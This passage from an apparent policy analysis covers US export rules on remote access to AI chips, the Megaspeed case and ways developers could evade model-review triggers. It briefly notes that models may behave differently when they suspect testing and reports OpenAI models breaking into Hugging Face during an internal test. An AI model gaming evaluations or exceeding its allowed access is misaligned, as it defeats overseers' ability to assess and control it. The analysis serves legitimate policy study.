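Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces this gap to BIS's old opinions on cloud computing, which treated a company renting out computing power as exporting nothing. The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 restricted shipments, including those to Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, as BIS confirmed in June 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to put H100s in its own building in Malaysia but could generally rent the same chips from a Singaporean company next door.

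BIS and Congress both knew that barred users could use chips remotely. BIS's January 2026 policy made exporters confirm that no barred user would get access, even remotely, to the chips they sent to China, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House voted to give BIS power over remote access in September 2024 and again in January 2026, the second time by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate did not act on either bill.

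Officials who disliked a rental deal had to ask the companies to cancel it. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a New York Times report that officials approached Oracle about a $7 billion deal to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent. Kessler, the head of BIS, reportedly told colleagues that Lutnick had issues with cancelling the deal because that would halt a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. So officials had noticed this deal but could not agree on whether to stop it.

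BIS finally issued a rule on November 16, 2026, which took effect three days later. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes the bureau's unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The rule controls the delivery of chips to a data centre rather than the rental of their computing power, so BIS did not need the new powers that Congress had been considering. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. That is about 760 H100s, which could do a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in roughly four months at 40 percent of their rated speed.

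Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the rule deals with some obvious ways around it. BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that are networked to work as one. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive, whoever has the chips then needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get one.

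Like the old limits, the new one gives customers a reason to stay just below it. A company that wants 2,000 H100s might rent them in smaller groups from several unconnected operators, though this would make a single large training run much harder. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts. These systems can run on the same chips as a language model, so officials may struggle to tell from outside which one a customer is running.

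BIS has kept some discretion to deal with evasion. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting another senior official. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports. The rule thus combines a general requirement with a country list that officials can extend, and it binds every supplier. To do the same by letter, BIS would have needed to know already which suppliers and data centres to write to.

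### Officials who notice too late, and companies that do not ask

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. According to Rogelberg, The Information reported that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary also shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a government statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, but BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 23, 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). BIS listed six others at the same time (Pereira, 2026, *Megaspeed hit with US trade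 ban*).

Treasury Secretary Bessent said that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had all wanted the listing "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen". President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China. A better explanation may be that prosecutors asked Commerce to wait while they built a criminal case, as they sometimes do with other agencies. For more than a year after Nvidia dropped Megaspeed, no public order required other suppliers to avoid it. A discretionary control can fail because officials know about a problem and choose not to act, and a company that expects this has little need to hide.

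The other weakness is that much of a supplier's liability under the catch-all controls depends on what it knew. "Did Nvidia know their client?" Bessent asked, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Bessent says anyone at Nvidia should answer for chips reaching China*. BIS counts wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but it has to prove that the company saw a high probability of a forbidden use and chose not to ask. A company that sells through a distributor and asks little leaves fewer records of what it knew than one that checks its customers carefully. BIS could reconstruct Applied Materials' reasoning almost week by week because the company's staff had discussed it in emails.

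The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can alert a company to a suspicious customer with a "red flag" letter, but only after officials have spotted the customer. A presumption works better. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an advanced chip is presumed to be restricted, so a foundry that does not ask about its customer cannot ship without a licence. The November 2026 rule made the presumption harder to overcome for chip designers in certain countries.

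Congress could write a similar presumption for AI. A developer above some threshold would have to treat its model as having dangerous cyber abilities until a proper test showed otherwise. That would remove much of the developer's incentive to avoid testing for those abilities.

### Ways around a model review

Most of the ways a developer could avoid a review of its models are also ordinary business decisions, which makes evasion hard to prove. For example, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models below 10²⁶ operations, but efficient training saves money whether or not there is a law.

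A developer can keep a capable model under a limit on training operations by using better algorithms or by having the model do more of its computing when it answers. The H20 chip similarly scored low on the measure BIS had chosen but high on one it had left out. A capability test would catch such a model, and so would an official with the power to designate it, but in both cases someone would first have to test a model that the compute limit did not flag.

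A developer could evade a rule based on score increases by releasing improvements in small steps. Suppose the rule requires review of any model that scores 10 points higher on a test than the developer's previous release. Five updates of 4 points each would add 20 points without triggering a review. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring that each update be compared with the last version officials reviewed, or by setting an absolute score that triggers review. A discretionary trigger has no such loophole, but officials would have to follow every update to know when to use it.

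A developer can avoid a review tied to release by keeping its best model for its own research. An unreleased model can still cause harm, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A rule that applies during training, or to the company as a whole, would cover internal use. An export letter could cover it only partly, through foreign staff who work with the weights.

A developer may avoid review by publishing a model's weights. Export rules generally do not apply to published software, and the White House framework leaves out open models, so only a duty to give notice or undergo testing before publication would help. Few companies would publish a model just to escape review, because they would be giving away their product. But the exemption leaves a developer that already planned to publish with no reason to submit the model first.

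A developer could try to avoid review by releasing its model from another country. Sending model weights abroad is an export, so BIS, if it learned of the plan, could stop an American developer from moving a finished model to a foreign subsidiary. It would have much less power over a model the subsidiary trained itself. The EU avoids part of this problem by applying its rules to any model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The United States could do the same, but this would not protect anyone from an attacker who used the model elsewhere.

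| Route | Trigger likely to miss it | Trigger likely to catch it | Information the government would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training below a compute limit | Fixed: training operations | Fixed: capability test. Mixed: power to designate smaller models | Test results for models below the limit, and the developer's total spending |
| Small steps | Fixed: size of the gain since the last release | Fixed: absolute score, or gain since the last review. Discretionary, if officials follow the updates | A record of updates and regular retests |
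| Internal use only | Any trigger tied to release | Fixed: training operations or company spending | Reports on internal models, what they do and who has access |
| Publishing weights | Discretionary order after publication | Fixed or mixed trigger that applies before publication | Advance notice and tests without the developer's safeguards |
| Release from abroad | Fixed rule limited to American developers | Fixed rule for every model on the US market. Discretionary letter, if the weights leave the United States | Who owns the developer, where it trained the model and where it keeps the weights |

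Several of these answers include capability tests, but a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. That would weaken any trigger based on test results, whether fixed or discretionary. Monitoring may not make up for this weakness, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found signs in pre-release tests that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

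If a law covers only developers that spend more than a certain amount, a developer could also evade it by dividing the spending among several legal entities. In a letter to President Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed covering any developer that had spent $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year or had AI revenue of $500 million. The proposal would count affiliated companies together. BIS similarly based its November chip rule on a customer's ultimate parent company.

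Overall, a developer can more easily evade a fixed criterion by designing around it, and a discretionary order by going unnoticed. The difference matters less for the few leading American developers, which officials already watch closely, than for smaller or foreign developers that officials have no particular reason to think about. A fixed rule would at least apply to those developers automatically if their models or spending were above the threshold.

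### What officials have to be told

Lutnick could act in June only because Amazon's researchers had found a bypass and Amazon's chief executive happened to be on the phone with the White House. A government that relies on discretion needs to get information more regularly than that, and it mostly has to get it from developers.

Some laws already require reports. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. California also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, one of the few duties that cover unreleased models.

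These duties have gaps where discretion would be most useful. Both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer whose models all fall below that threshold has nothing to report, however capable they are. California's definition of an incident mostly covers events that have caused injury or greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report a bypass like Amazon's, which had hurt nobody.

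A duty to report can have a much lower threshold than a duty to wait for approval, because filing a report burdens a developer far less than delaying a launch. Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended that developers report incidents whether or not they had released the model. Its example was the unauthorised access in April to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared only with selected partners. The group also suggested using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, to require reports on cyber and weapons risks. The Biden administration used the same law in a 2023 order that made developers report their largest training runs, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

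Three kinds of report would cover most of the evasion routes in the table. A developer would notify the government before a large training run and before publishing weights. It would report any substantial gain in capability since the last review, including in a model it used only internally. It would also report serious incidents and near misses, and would have to keep the logs so that investigators could check its account.

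Developers would have a reason to understate flaws, because they would be reporting to a government that can shut them down. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a developer may describe its next flaw as minor or ask its testers to put less in writing. Amazon's researchers may also hesitate to report flaws.

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem with pilots, who were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty. Congress could let AI developers report near misses to a body with no power over releases, and protect them from fines for what they disclosed. This would work for flaws that the developer had already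 fixed. If attackers were already using a flaw, the developer would have to report it directly to officials who could restrict the model, so it could still lose its product even if it were protected from fines.
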